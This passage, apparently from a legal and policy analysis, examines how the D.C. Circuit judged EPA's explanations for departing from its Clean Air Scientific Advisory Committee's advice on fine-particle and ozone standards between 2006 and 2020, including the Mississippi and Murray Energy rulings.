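The groups also objected that a PM10 limit covers fine particles as well as coarse ones. In 1999 the same court had rejected PM10 as a measure of coarse particles because EPA had not justified this overlap. This time EPA argued that the overlap makes the limit on coarse particles stricter in cities, where the evidence of harm was strongest, partly because coarse particles can pick up contaminants from fine ones. For example, if a city has 40 µg/m³ of fine particles and a rural area has 10, a PM10 limit of 150 allows 110 µg/m³ of coarse particles in the city and 140 in the rural area. The court accepted this argument,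 and EPA kept PM10 as its measure.

Environmental groups also lost when they challenged EPA's decision to abolish its annual limit on coarse particles. CASAC had agreed that the limit was unnecessary, and the groups had failed to raise one of their main arguments during the comment period.

These rulings are weaker evidence of the court's independence from the advisers than the ruling on the risk assessment, in which the court sided with EPA against both CASAC and the staff. By contrast, CASAC had supported abolishing the annual limit, and EPA said the committee also supported the agency's level of daily protection.

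### How much the duty to explain contributed

EPA would probably have lost much of this case even if Congress had never required it to respond to CASAC. Under the ordinary test of rationality alone, the court could have rejected EPA's treatment of the children's studies, its unexplained change of position since 1997 and its prediction based on Philadelphia and Los Angeles. The court rejected the visibility standard mainly because EPA had not set the target that the Act requires.

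The D.C. Circuit mentioned the duty to explain while discussing the short-term studies, and said in the same sentence that it also considers the staff's analysis. It then found EPA's answer to CASAC inadequate. But it sent the annual standard back because EPA had not explained why 15 micrograms per cubic meter protected public health, and it did not separately hold that EPA had violated section 307(d). The duty strengthened the challengers' case on one issue, but it is hard to argue that it had any greater legal effect.

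CASAC's advice probably mattered more as a source of arguments that judges could follow. Before the final rule, CASAC had identified the three short-term studies, the cities with steady pollution and the meaningless county comparison, and the court used all of them. Because EPA had to publish a reply, the judges could compare it with CASAC's criticisms. The lung association and the states could have raised the same points in their comments, but an agency can dismiss interested parties more easily than its own official advisers.

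Bachmann (2009), a former EPA official who had a major staff role in the 2006 standards, thought the ruling suggested a limit to the court's deference on science. He noted that the judges "took strong notice" of EPA's conflict with both CASAC and its own staff. Legal Planet argued that the staff featured nearly as prominently in the ruling as the committee.

This makes it difficult to say how much CASAC's advice mattered on its own. CASAC wanted an annual limit below 15 even if EPA cut the daily one, while the staff would have accepted 15 with a daily limit below 35. Neither group supported the combination EPA chose, and both wanted a midday standard for visibility. The staff had raised the children's studies and CASAC had not, and EPA still lost on that issue. The case includes no dispute in which CASAC opposed the Administrator and the staff supported him, which would be the most useful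 test.

CASAC may also have made the staff's views more effective. As Legal Planet pointed out, EPA sends the staff paper to the committee in a public proceeding, so the staff's views enter the record even if the Administrator later overrules them. But the statute did not require EPA to write the staff paper, so this protection depended partly on agency practice.

In *Another Loss For the Bush EPA*, Jaffe (2009) thought the court had given the advisers too much weight. He expected EPA to "think twice" before departing from CASAC and its staff again, and regretted this because he saw the final choice as a policy decision for the president and his appointees. The objection has some force, since two panel members had also called the choice between 12 and 15 a policy decision. Lippmann, who reported the majority's advice, also thought CASAC should avoid policy advice as far as possible.

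EPA lost because its explanation was inadequate, not because it had made a policy choice. The D.C. Circuit let it discount the risk assessment and left open whether it could reject the visibility target. Johnson had said that the short-term studies were evidence for a different standard, but he could not show that this other standard would address the danger they described. He had not said that he accepted CASAC's account of the danger and was willing to tolerate the remaining risk. The court faced a defence based more openly on policy when it reviewed the 2008 ozone standard.

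## The 2008 ozone standard and the line between science and policy

In March 2008, about eighteen months after the fine-particle decision, Stephen Johnson again set a primary standard weaker than CASAC had advised, this time for ozone. His explanation resembled the one that failed in 2009, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in *Mississippi*. The court decided that the explanation EPA must give for rejecting CASAC's advice depends on whether that advice is a scientific finding or a policy judgment, and that CASAC had not made clear which it was offering. But the court sent back the secondary standard, which protects plants, because EPA had never decided how much protection plants needed.

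### A ceiling of 0.070 and a standard of 0.075

The 1997 ozone standard was nominally 0.08 ppm, but EPA's rounding rules let a site reach 0.084 ppm and still comply. In October 2006, CASAC told Johnson that the standard needed to be "substantially reduced", and its 23-member ozone panel unanimously recommended 0.060 to 0.070 ppm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, the panel took this position within a month of CASAC's protest over fine particles.

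The panel cited studies that linked ozone to asthma attacks, hospital admissions and deaths, sometimes at concentrations below the existing limit. In laboratory experiments, breathing 0.06 ppm of ozone had reduced lung function in some healthy people, and children and people with asthma tend to react more strongly. In its risk assessment, EPA also predicted health benefits from lowering ozone to 0.064 ppm, the lowest level it had modelled. CASAC repeated its advice in March 2007, when it wrote that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no greater than 0.070 ppm.

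EPA agreed that the existing limit was too weak. In July 2007 it proposed a limit between 0.070 and 0.075, which still included the top of CASAC's range. Johnson chose 0.075 in the final rule, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2008).

Members of the panel were pleased that Johnson had lowered the limit, but they did not endorse the new one. CASAC wrote to him again on April 7, 2008, eleven days after EPA published the rule. USDA's *Utah Animal Feeding Operations Study* (2022) includes a passage from this letter on the secondary standard, in which the committee hoped that EPA could support a "scientifically-defensible" cumulative measure in its next review. The letter came too late to influence the rule, and the D.C. Circuit judged EPA's reply against the letters of 2006 and 2007.

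### Thirty people in a chamber

Much of the dispute concerned two experiments that William Adams published in 2002 and 2006. In each, thirty healthy adults breathed controlled amounts of ozone for 6.6 hours while Adams measured how much air they could force out of their lungs. He tested 0.06 and 0.08 ppm but nothing in between, so neither experiment directly tested CASAC's ceiling of 0.070 or EPA's choice of 0.075.

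The results at 0.08 ppm of ozone were robust. At 0.06 ppm, the amount of air a few people could force out in one second fell by at least 10%, a loss EPA considers harmful for someone with asthma. The number of people affected depends on how the loss is measured. EPA's *Final Brief for Respondent* (2012) gives 7% of subjects by one measure and 20% of those in the 2002 experiment by another, or about two and six people out of thirty, respectively. The D.C. Circuit found no account in the record that put the number above six.

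Scientists also disagreed about whether the average loss at 0.06 ppm was statistically significant. Adams thought it was not. He had compared several patterns of exposure at six points in time, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance, so he used the Scheffé test, which guards against such false positives.

In March 2007 another scientist, Richard Smith, sent CASAC's panel a reanalysis of the 2006 data. He tested only whether people's lung function fell more from the start to the end of the session when they breathed 0.06 ppm of ozone than when they breathed filtered air. He used a paired t test, which compares each person's results under the two conditions, and found a statistically significant effect. EPA repeated the calculation that June and agreed with him. In October Adams objected that people were drawing conclusions his own results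 could not support.

EPA accepted that 0.06 ppm had a small average effect on the chamber subjects, but a statistically significant average does not show how many people nationwide would suffer a harmful loss of lung function. EPA called the evidence "very limited" because each experiment had only thirty subjects and no one had replicated the results. Adams had measured only lung function and symptoms. Chamber studies had shown inflammation and the other effects that concerned EPA only at 0.080 ppm and above.

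Some of CASAC's advisers had similar doubts. One called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought the responses at 0.06 ppm might be normal variation in people's lungs. CASAC had attached these comments to its letters, and the court quoted them when it explained why EPA could be sceptical of the results.

Both groups of challengers attacked EPA's use of the experiments. Mississippi and the industry groups said the agency was wrong to disagree with Adams about his own data, while the states and environmental groups seeking a stricter limit said the results at 0.06 ppm required one. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that EPA could use the data to answer a different question than Adams had, and that the small sample was a rational reason to give the results little weight. When the environmental groups pointed out that EPA had relied on non-significant results in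 earlier ozone reviews, the court replied that EPA may use uncertain results but does not have to.

### How doubts about the chamber studies spread

EPA also had more than 250 epidemiological studies, which compare pollution and illness across large populations. Some found associations between ozone and ill health at concentrations well below 0.075 ppm. Others found associations even after researchers excluded days when ozone exceeded 0.08 ppm. But people breathe ozone together with other pollutants, so such studies cannot easily show that ozone was the cause. EPA used the chamber experiments to judge whether an effect of ozone was biologically plausible, and argued that its plausibility became less certain at much lower concentrations.

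The risk assessment depended on the same research. CASAC had called the assessment "well done, balanced and reasonably communicated", but had also warned EPA that the results were only as reliable as its data. If EPA did not trust the evidence at low concentrations, it had little reason to trust the number of illnesses a model predicted from that evidence.

Doubts about the results at 0.06 ppm thus weakened all three kinds of evidence. EPA argued in its brief that because the panel had used the Adams experiments both as direct evidence and as support for the epidemiology, Johnson could rationally choose a higher limit if he gave them less weight. EPA's lawyers added that even CASAC could not have found the experiments decisive, because it was willing to accept limits well above 0.060. That is a fair argument against 0.060, but it does little to show why 0.075 was better than 0.070.

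Johnson explained that last step only in general terms. He said a limit below 0.075 would significantly improve public health only if the risk persisted at concentrations well below those in the main chamber studies and if ozone caused the effects that epidemiologists had associated with it. He was "not prepared to make these assumptions". He thought that lowering the limit further made additional benefits less likely and increased the risk of requiring more than necessary. He also said that CASAC's recommendation seemed to mix science and policy, and that the choice of level was his to make because there was "no bright line" in the evidence.

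EPA had accepted some evidence that supported a stricter limit. It thought that studies of healthy people probably underestimated the effects on people with asthma. Its exposure assessment also estimated how many children would breathe more than 0.080, 0.070 and 0.060 ppm under different standards, although EPA was less confident about the health effects at the lower benchmarks. Johnson answered that 0.075 ppm was "appreciably below" 0.080 ppm, the level at which experiments had clearly shown harm in healthy adults, though the difference is only about 6%. The court saw no reason to doubt his description, and it did not say how large the gap had to be.

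### The court's test

The states and environmental groups argued that EPA had also violated its duty to explain why it departed from CASAC's advice. EPA replied that the duty was "straightforward" and did not change the deferential standard of review. It argued that the question was whether Johnson could reasonably judge the uncertainty to be greater than CASAC had, and that he had explained why he did.

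The D.C. Circuit set a more demanding test, requiring EPA to be "precise" about why it disagrees with CASAC. If EPA disputes CASAC's scientific analysis, it must give "a sound scientific reason", and the court will check whether substantial evidence in the record supports EPA's position. EPA may instead accept the analysis and explain the policy considerations that led it to a different level. Judges cannot check a policy judgment against the record in the same way, so they mainly look for arbitrary or irrational reasoning.

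Under this test, EPA cannot turn a scientific dispute into a policy dispute just by calling the evidence uncertain, because the court regarded the degree of uncertainty as itself a scientific question. Even if CASAC has admitted some doubt, EPA has to explain why the evidence does not justify the committee's confidence in it. For example, if the members say that the studies are incomplete but that, in their expert judgment, harm at a certain level is likely, EPA must give a scientific reason for disagreeing.

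Johnson's explanation was weak by this measure, because he had referred generally to declining certainty below 0.075 and had made no specific finding about 0.070. But the judges could not tell whether CASAC had made one either. The committee's statement that overwhelming evidence supported a limit of no more than 0.070 might have meant that people would suffer harm at 0.070, or that a limit of 0.070 would protect them with a suitable margin of safety. In its October 2006 letter, the committee had acknowledged scientific uncertainty about the level that would be "fully-protective".

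The court therefore assumed that CASAC, like EPA, had considered uncertain evidence and decided how much protection was enough. The court said both had to make such policy judgments, but "it is to EPA's judgment that we must defer". Because CASAC had not specified the basis for its ceiling, EPA could satisfy the duty to explain by citing scientific uncertainty and general considerations of public health policy.

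CASAC's advice had more effect where it was clear. The committee had written to Johnson that there was no scientific justification for keeping the limit at 0.08 ppm. When Mississippi and the industry groups argued that the evidence did not support a stricter limit, the court said EPA could surely rely on this unanimous view. The letter helped EPA defend tightening the standard, but it did not oblige EPA to tighten it as far as the panel wanted.

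### If CASAC had found harm at 0.070

The judges said that if CASAC had reached a scientific conclusion that adverse effects were likely at 0.070 ppm, EPA's failure to justify its uncertainty about effects at that level would have been "unacceptable".

If the panel's letter had also said, "In our judgment, ozone at 0.070 ppm is likely to cause adverse effects in people with asthma," EPA would have lost, even if the studies, the recommended range and Johnson's explanation had stayed the same. It would have lost because Johnson never explained why he doubted that ozone at that level would harm people.

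EPA might still have kept 0.075 with a better explanation. Johnson could have replied that Adams had tested only thirty people at a time, that no one had tested any concentration between 0.06 and 0.08, and that the epidemiology could not reliably separate ozone from other pollutants at low levels. Most of this was already in the record, and the court accepted similar points elsewhere in its opinion. But Johnson would have had to explain why these points made harm at 0.070 less likely than the panel believed.

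In a footnote, the court said EPA could instead have accepted that ozone has effects at 0.070 ppm but explained why they were not severe enough to count as "adverse". That argument would have been awkward in 2008, because EPA had already said that the larger losses of lung function Adams found at 0.06 ppm should count as adverse for people with asthma.

Accepting the finding in full and departing from the advice for policy reasons would have been harder still. Johnson would have had to say that ozone at 0.070 ppm was likely to harm people with asthma and that he was setting the limit at 0.075 anyway. The Clean Air Act does not require zero risk, and he could have argued that the harm would be rare. But he would also have had to show that the limit protected sensitive groups with an adequate margin of safety, and he could not have cited the cost of a stricter one. EPA therefore has much less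 room to accept the science and depart from the advice on policy grounds when the scientists have found that harm is likely at or below the level it wants.

The panel also might not have been able to agree on the extra sentence. Its 23 members had different views of the Adams experiments, and they could all support the same range without agreeing on the effects at each level within it. A vote on the effects at 0.070 might have split the panel instead of producing a unanimous recommendation.

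### The request for a rehearing

In September 2013 the environmental groups asked the judges to reconsider the ruling on the primary standard. The *Petition for Panel Rehearing* (2013), which the environmental law organisation Earthjustice filed for the American Lung Association and others, argued mainly that EPA had never explained how a limit of 0.075 provided a margin of safety. It did not challenge the test for departures from CASAC's advice.

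CASAC had complained about the same omission in March 2007, when it told EPA that the final staff paper did not address the margin of safety and should. Earthjustice argued that Johnson had still not provided the explanation and that the judges had supplied it themselves. It also showed that he had used almost the same words in 2006 to defend the annual fine-particle standard, which the court had rejected.

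The comparison with the fine-particle case is a good one, although the two records differed. In that case, EPA had also dismissed relevant studies of children without a good reason. In the ozone case, the judges thought EPA had consistently considered sensitive groups. Earthjustice replied that considering these groups does not explain how a particular limit protects them, and that the court had treated the lack of such an explanation as a separate failure in 2009.

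In December 2013 the court reissued its opinion with the same result but a revised discussion of the margin of safety. In July the court had written that it had overturned EPA's decisions on this question only for "egregious procedural errors". The judges removed that phrase after Earthjustice objected to it, and wrote instead that EPA can lose if, for example, it fails to give appropriate consideration to how pollution affects sensitive groups. They kept the footnote about effects that are not severe enough to be adverse, although Earthjustice had asked them to remove it.

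### Why the secondary standard failed

Ozone injures leaves and slows the growth of crops and of trees such as aspen, ponderosa pine and black cherry. The injury depends on how much ozone a plant takes in over the growing season, so ozone levels on a few bad days are a poor measure of it. EPA's staff and CASAC therefore preferred a measure that sums weighted hourly concentrations over three months, expressed in ppm-hours. Without the weights, 210 hours at 0.10 ppm would add up to 21 ppm-hours.

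The staff recommended that EPA consider seasonal limits from 7 to 21 ppm-hours. CASAC agreed with the lower end of that range but wanted the upper end to be no higher than 15. All but one of its panel members supported a separate cumulative standard, and the committee unanimously advised that it was "not appropriate" to keep protecting vegetation with a standard identical to the primary one.

Johnson agreed that a seasonal measure was the most biologically relevant, but he made the secondary standard identical to the primary standard, at 0.075 ppm over eight hours. EPA had compared this with a seasonal limit of 21 ppm-hours and found essentially no county that would meet the eight-hour standard but exceed the seasonal one. Johnson concluded that a seasonal limit was unlikely to provide extra protection and might require more than was necessary.

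The comparison had the same weakness as EPA's 2006 comparison of visibility standards. A limit of 21 ppm-hours was the most lenient the staff had suggested and well above anything CASAC had recommended. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the eight-hour standard would protect plants less than other seasonal limits in the recommended ranges, and that EPA had not explained why it considered only the 21 ppm-hour limit.

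EPA could also make comparisons only in places where it had measurements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone Air Quality Standards*, 639 of the country's roughly 3,000 counties had ozone monitors. Johnson recognised that some unmonitored areas might have a lot of ozone over a season but few high eight-hour averages, so the eight-hour standard might not protect their plants enough. He said the number and size of these areas were difficult to determine.

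The court mainly objected that EPA had never decided that 21 ppm-hours was the right amount of protection. EPA's lawyers said Johnson had identified it as a target when he "focused" on it in the final rule. They pointed to evidence that a limit of 21 ppm-hours would prevent yield losses of more than 10% in half of the crop cases studied. Researchers had also found that some tree seedlings lost up to 40% of their growth at exposures above that level.

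These figures could have begun an explanation, but Johnson had not said in the rule why that much damage was acceptable. Following its 2009 ruling on visibility, the court remanded the secondary standard but left it in force.

EPA lost because the court found that it had skipped a step required by the Act, not because CASAC's advice on plants was firmer than its advice on the primary standard. The court did not decide whether Johnson had properly answered the committee. He had accepted CASAC's scientific view of the best way to measure exposure and relied on uncertainty about the level, which looks much like the kind of departure the court allows. But to defend that departure as policy, he first had to say how much damage to plants was too much.

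### The White House's part

Johnson's draft had included a separate secondary standard, which the White House opposed shortly before he signed the rule on March 12. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (2008), the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations, described the exchange in a letter to him that day. The head of the office had sent him a memorandum on March 6 setting out "significant reservations" about the draft. According to the letter, the draft's secondary standard would have differed from the primary one "in form, though not in effect".

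If the two standards would have had the same effect, the draft's seasonal limit must have been lenient, probably at or near the 21 ppm-hours that EPA used in its comparison. The White House would then have been objecting to a new kind of standard, not to any immediate increase in protection. But once EPA had adopted a seasonal standard, a later Administrator could have tightened it just by changing the number.

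EPA acknowledged in the final rule that Johnson had "fully considered the President's views", but said the record supported his decision and the reasons for it. The states that had sued argued that the Act requires the Administrator's own judgment, and that EPA deserved no deference to the extent that the decision had come from the budget office or the President.

EPA answered in its brief that it was "not remarkable" for a president to express a view on a draft rule, and that Congress had expected other parts of the government to comment. EPA accepted that Johnson's decision might match what the White House had recommended, but argued that the court should consider only whether he had given a rational explanation.

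The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this argument because it had already found the explanation inadequate. The records show that the White House objected to a separate standard and that Johnson dropped it within a week. White House influence is therefore likely, but the records don't prove that Johnson would otherwise have kept the draft. The duty to explain did little to settle the question, because it required him to tell CASAC why he had rejected its advice, but not whose objections had persuaded him.

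### Is the test a good one?

In *Mississippi*, the court accepted EPA's vague explanation for departing from an ambiguous recommendation. Johnson did not have to say what he thought would happen at 0.070 ppm, because CASAC had not clearly said what it thought would happen. An Administrator who wants to depart from the committee's advice therefore benefits when the advice is unclear.

The court may also have been too quick to assume that CASAC's ceiling of 0.070 was a policy judgment. The committee had admitted uncertainty about the level that would fully protect people, which explains why its range extended down to 0.060. But the members may have doubted whether 0.070 was low enough and still been confident that anything higher was unsafe. CASAC's later statement that the limit should be "no greater than" 0.070 fits this reading well.

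On the other hand, EPA cannot rebut a scientific finding if it cannot tell whether the committee has made one. The duty to explain was also only one check on Johnson, who had done more than call the choice a policy matter. Before the judges considered that duty, they examined how he had treated the chamber experiments, the epidemiology and the risk assessment, and they found his reasons rational.

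Still, the court could have required EPA to address both possible meanings of the advice. Johnson would have had to say whether he thought harm was likely at 0.070 and, if not, why he thought a smaller margin of safety than CASAC's was adequate. EPA would have needed to write only a few more paragraphs. The requirement would have fit the purpose of the duty, which Congress created so that the committee's views would carry some weight, but it would also have given CASAC less reason to write clearly.

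The result of the test also depends heavily on how the scientists draft their letters. CASAC wrote its advice on ozone more than six years before the court told it to be precise about the basis for its recommendations, and it had no chance to clarify afterwards. A committee of doctors and plant scientists might reasonably have thought it was enough to recommend a range unanimously and summarize the evidence.

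The panel's 23 members may find it difficult to agree on a sentence about the likely effects at a given level. To stay unanimous, they could recommend a wider range, which would leave EPA more room to act without departing from the advice. But a precise statement of those effects would also be useful outside court. The public cannot tell from CASAC's letters whether a limit of 0.075 exposed people to harm that the scientists expected or only gave them a smaller margin of safety than the scientists wanted.

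Science and policy are not always separable. Earthjustice maintained that whether a health effect is adverse is a scientific question, which doctors can answer with the American Thoracic Society's criteria. The court suggested in a footnote that EPA may decide for itself that an effect is not severe enough. Both positions seem partly right. Doctors can say how a 10% loss of lung function affects someone with asthma, but medicine alone does not determine how much discomfort or limitation the government should prevent.

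Even choosing a statistical test can involve a policy judgment. Adams used one that was less likely to find an effect where none existed, but more likely to miss a real one. Which error is worse depends partly on whether the purpose is to publish a laboratory finding or to protect people with asthma. EPA had a good technical reason to prefer the paired t test, which fitted the agency's question better, but the choice still determined whether the effect at 0.06 ppm counted as statistically significant.

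The D.C. Circuit did not claim that scientists deal only with facts and Administrators only with values. Its test can work if CASAC states separately the harm it expects at a given concentration and the margin of safety it would add. EPA would then need evidence to dispute the expected harm, but it could choose a different margin by explaining how much risk it would accept. How the test should treat the severity of an effect is less clear. The footnote seems to leave that to EPA, but as Earthjustice complained, no one had argued the point, because EPA had never denied that the effects in this case were adverse.

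## How advice and explanations changed after 2013

After *Mississippi*, CASAC had a reason to say which parts of its advice were scientific findings and which were policy. It did so in its next letter on ozone standards, sent to Administrator Gina McCarthy on June 26, 2014. In the answers attached to the letter, CASAC (2014) recalled the court's criticism and said the 0.075 ppm standard had survived because CASAC's own advice had been unclear.

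In 2019 the D.C. Circuit relied on the labels to uphold a primary standard weaker than CASAC wanted. But in the same ruling it sent the secondary standard back to EPA because the agency had not addressed some of the committee's more specific scientific advice.

### The 2014 ozone letter

The ozone panel, chaired by Christopher Frey, consisted of CASAC's seven members and 13 other experts, according to his university, NC State (2014). CASAC again recommended a primary standard from 0.060 to 0.070 ppm. It called this range a scientific judgment and acknowledged that choosing a level within it was a policy judgment under the Clean Air Act. It then recommended a level lower than 0.070 ppm, which it called "our policy advice".

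By then, researchers had tested ozone between the two concentrations that Adams used. Healthy young adults who breathed 0.072 ppm for 6.6 hours had lost lung function and reported symptoms, and CASAC noted that this combination met the American Thoracic Society's definition of an adverse effect. CASAC expected people with asthma to react at lower concentrations. The bottom of the range, 0.060 ppm, was the lowest concentration at which experiments had found inflamed lungs and abnormally large losses of lung function.

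CASAC wrote that at 0.070 ppm there was "substantial scientific certainty of a variety of adverse effects", and that a standard at that level might not provide the margin of safety the law requires. EPA's staff had not reached conclusions that strong. But the committee had also included 0.070 ppm in the range it recommended on scientific grounds, which is odd given its confidence that this level was harmful.

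The committee probably kept 0.070 ppm in the range while advising against it as a compromise between members who disagreed about where the range should end. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee Comes to Agreement on Ozone Standard* describes a discussion in which members agreed that 0.072 ppm was inadequate and that 0.070 might be protective with a limited margin. Some wanted to go as low as 0.065, while others thought the evidence for that was insufficient.

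CASAC used the same two labels for the secondary standard, but less successfully. It recommended a seasonal limit of 7 to 15 ppm-hours as a scientific matter. It then said, as a "policy recommendation", that 15 would be enough to protect crop yields in general, a level below 10 was needed to reduce leaf injury, and 7 would protect tree growth. These are mostly scientific claims about plants, despite the policy label. In the attached answers, the committee described the figure for leaf injury as its "scientific judgment".

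The same distinction appeared after that review in a May 2023 draft letter on ozone, which the full committee had not yet approved. The draft described a range as a scientific judgment and the choice within it as a policy judgment (CASAC, 2023).

### Why the primary standard survived

In October 2015 EPA set both ozone standards at 0.070 ppm, the top of CASAC's range for the primary standard. E&E News reported that Frank O'Donnell of the advocacy group Clean Air Watch called the choice "an arbitrary decision in search of a rationale".

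McCarthy's rationale depended on the difference between breathing ozone at 0.070 ppm and living in a city that meets a 0.070 ppm standard. Ozone does more harm to people who are breathing hard, and few children exercise outdoors for hours on the worst days. EPA estimated that in cities that just met the new standard, no child would be exposed to 0.080 ppm twice in a year while active, and almost none would be exposed to 0.070 ppm twice. Between 96% and more than 99% of children, depending on the city, would avoid a second exposure to 0.060 ppm.

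This was a reasonable answer to the committee's concern, but it depended on counting repeated exposures, and CASAC had also considered single ones. In the draft figures it reviewed, 3% to 10% of children would breathe 0.060 ppm or more at least once under a standard of 0.070 ppm. EPA preferred repeated exposures because its model counted how many children encountered ozone, not how many it harmed. The experiments did not show that the first exposure is harmless, so the preference was partly a judgment about how much risk to accept.

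In *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), environmental groups argued that EPA had never refuted CASAC's finding of adverse effects at 0.070 ppm. The D.C. Circuit replied that the advice to go below 0.070 was "policy—not scientific—advice". The court owed EPA deference on policy, and 0.070 was within the range that CASAC had recommended on the science. The groups also cited data suggesting that 18,000 children would repeatedly breathe 0.070 ppm or more in the worst year and location. The court answered that a primary standard for ozone need not eliminate all risk.

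The result is hard to reconcile with *Mississippi*, where the court said EPA would have to justify its doubts if CASAC reached a scientific conclusion that harm was likely at 0.070. This time CASAC had written very nearly that, but EPA still won. The judges treated the finding as part of an effort to influence EPA's policy judgment, so EPA did not have to rebut it as science.

A finding of harm is still scientific when a committee uses it to support policy advice. The court could have asked EPA either to dispute the finding or to accept it and explain why the remaining risk was tolerable. McCarthy arguably did the second with her exposure estimates, so she might have won anyway. But the court would then have ruled on her answer to the finding, rather than relying largely on CASAC's labeling of its advice as policy.

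The Act also requires EPA to explain an important difference from "any" CASAC recommendation, and it makes no exception for policy advice. EPA had given reasons for choosing 0.070, so the court did not have to decide whether the agency could have ignored the policy advice altogether.

CASAC's wording also mattered to the question of when a loss of lung function counts as adverse. In 2008 EPA had said that a 10% loss should count as adverse for sensitive people, and new experiments had found such losses at 0.060 to 0.063 ppm. In 2015 EPA decided that a temporary loss counted as adverse only if it came with symptoms, as the American Thoracic Society's guidelines suggested. It noted that CASAC had been "conditional" about the losses at 0.060 ppm. The committee had been inconsistent. In one place it wrote that such losses "could be adverse" for people with lung disease, but in another it counted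 clinically significant losses in healthy adults at 0.060 ppm among the adverse effects. The court accepted EPA's new definition.

The committee would have had to leave 0.070 out of its scientific range to constrain EPA more. An Administrator who still chose 0.070 would then have had to give a scientific reason for departing from scientific advice. But excluding 0.070 would have required the members to agree that the evidence itself ruled it out, and some of them apparently did not think it did.

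### One growing season or three

EPA again rejected a seasonal limit for the secondary standard and kept the eight-hour one, but it used a seasonal measure, the W126 index, to decide how strict the eight-hour limit should be. This time it also named a target, as the court had required in 2013. Growing seasons should average no more than 17 ppm-hours over three years.

That target was above CASAC's upper limit of 15 ppm-hours, but EPA had a scientific reason for most of the difference. CASAC had called a 6% loss of growth in the median tree species "unacceptably high", and in the data it used, that loss occurred at 17 ppm-hours. EPA dropped from those data a study of cottonwoods that had found extreme sensitivity but had not controlled for ozone and climate. Without the study, the 6% loss occurred at 19 ppm-hours, and EPA's target of 17 corresponded to a loss of 5.3%, almost the same as the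 5.2% loss at CASAC's limit of 15 in the original data.

The environmental groups objected that EPA had excluded the cottonwood results even though CASAC had used them in choosing its range. But CASAC had also told EPA that those results received "too much emphasis". The D.C. Circuit thought the advice was mixed and accepted EPA's decision.

EPA also had good reasons for departing from CASAC's suggested benchmark of 2% growth loss. The committee had cited a study in which, as it understood the results, aspens lost 2% of their growth each year and 21% over seven years. EPA found that the trees had lost more than 20% every year, so the study did not show small losses adding up to a large one. The only other report CASAC cited for the benchmark gave no explicit reason for it. The court found EPA's objections reasonable and noted that CASAC had offered 2% as one end of a range rather than a requirement.

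The court ruled against EPA on the averaging period. A national park that recorded 13, 14 and 24 ppm-hours in three successive seasons would average 17 and so meet EPA's target. Yet by EPA's own figures, exposure in the third season would reduce the median tree species' growth by more than 6%.

CASAC had preferred a limit for each year because the experiments measured damage over single years, and it did not think the data supported a three-year average. But it accepted that the Administrator might want one "as a policy matter", to stop areas moving in and out of compliance as the weather changed. In that case, it said, EPA should lower the limit to protect against a single very bad season. For example, if the worst season in three years was 15 ppm-hours and the average was 13, EPA should set the three-year limit at 13 to keep the worst season to 15.

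EPA adopted the three-year average but did not lower the limit to compensate. It argued that its limit of 17 ppm-hours was already somewhat below the 19 ppm-hours associated with a 6% loss. The court replied that CASAC had objected to a 6% loss in a single year, and that EPA had shown only that its target would prevent such a loss on average. Commenters had identified large national parks and wilderness areas that met the three-year target but still recorded 19 ppm-hours or more in single seasons.

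EPA's other defence was that damage over several years could matter more to the public than damage in one year. That might have been a legitimate policy reason, but it conflicted with what EPA had said elsewhere. The agency had relied on estimates of annual growth loss to choose its target. It had also accepted that ozone damage accumulates and that one bad season can affect how plants grow and reproduce later, so a cleaner season afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

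The court told EPA to lower the standard, explain why an unadjusted average was appropriate, or adopt the single-year index. It did not decide whether EPA could keep the eight-hour form. EPA had justified that form by showing that eight-hour readings closely tracked the three-year seasonal average, but this correlation was weak support until EPA could explain why the three-year average was the right comparison.

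CASAC's advice on averaging was more effective than its advice on the primary standard because it tied the policy choice to a scientific condition. McCarthy could choose a three-year average for stability, but she then had to address the damage that the average would conceal.

### Leaf injury and unexplained uncertainty

Ozone also leaves visible marks on leaves, which can spoil the scenery in places such as national parks. CASAC advised that reducing this injury required a limit of about 10 ppm-hours. EPA set no target for leaf injury, saying the evidence had too many "uncertainties and complexities". It predicted that the standard for tree growth would give leaves some extra protection.

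The D.C. Circuit rejected this explanation. EPA had controlled experiments, field surveys over several years and data from public lands, and had stated in its own scientific review that leaf injury was well documented. EPA had not explained why it could not choose a level from this evidence when CASAC could. Nothing in the record suggested that protecting tree growth would adequately protect leaves.

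EPA pointed out that reducing ozone also reduces injury at levels well above 10 ppm-hours, and that part of CASAC's recommended range was above 10. These points could have supported a target of 12 or 15, but not the lack of any target. EPA had made the same mistake of setting no target for visibility in 2006 and for plants in 2008.

The judges did not say that EPA must always find a number. They contrasted the case with a 2014 ruling that let EPA decline to set a new standard for the pollutants that cause acid rain. In that review, EPA had explained in detail why it could not form a reasoned judgment about the level of protection, and CASAC had agreed. On leaf injury, EPA had cited uncertainty with little further explanation, even though CASAC had given a number.

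The court quoted CASAC's description of 10 ppm-hours as its scientific judgment. It also quoted nearly the same advice from the committee's cover letter, without mentioning that the letter called it a policy recommendation. EPA would have had a stronger defence if the judges had treated that label as they treated the one on the primary standard. A committee needs to label its advice consistently if it wants those labels to carry legal weight.

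### The 2020 fine-particle decision: no common advice to answer

The labels help little when the committee disagrees about the science. In the review that ended in December 2020, CASAC split over whether to keep the annual PM2.5 standard at 12 µg/m³. The members who wanted to keep it thought the link between fine particles and death or serious illness was still substantially uncertain. The others cited studies that found associations in places where the long-term average was already below 12, and studies in which the association remained after researchers excluded exposures above 12.

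The Administrator kept the standard. He cited "important uncertainties and limitations" in the population studies and preferred to consider the studies together, which led him to the average of 13.5 µg/m³ described earlier. The D.C. Circuit later observed that his approach was in line with the views of the members who wanted no change.

The average of 13.5 was a weaker answer to the other members. A group of studies can have that average even if several of them found associations in air below 12. The average also gives no information about the analyses that excluded higher exposures, which researchers use to test whether high exposures alone account for the association. The Administrator said he was cautious about comparing the averages in individual studies directly with the standard, but he still noted that the average of those averages was above it.

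Because the committee had made no recommendation on the level, section 307(d) probably did not require the Administrator to respond to it further. When the committee is divided, an Administrator can therefore choose the view he prefers and cite the official advisers who share it.

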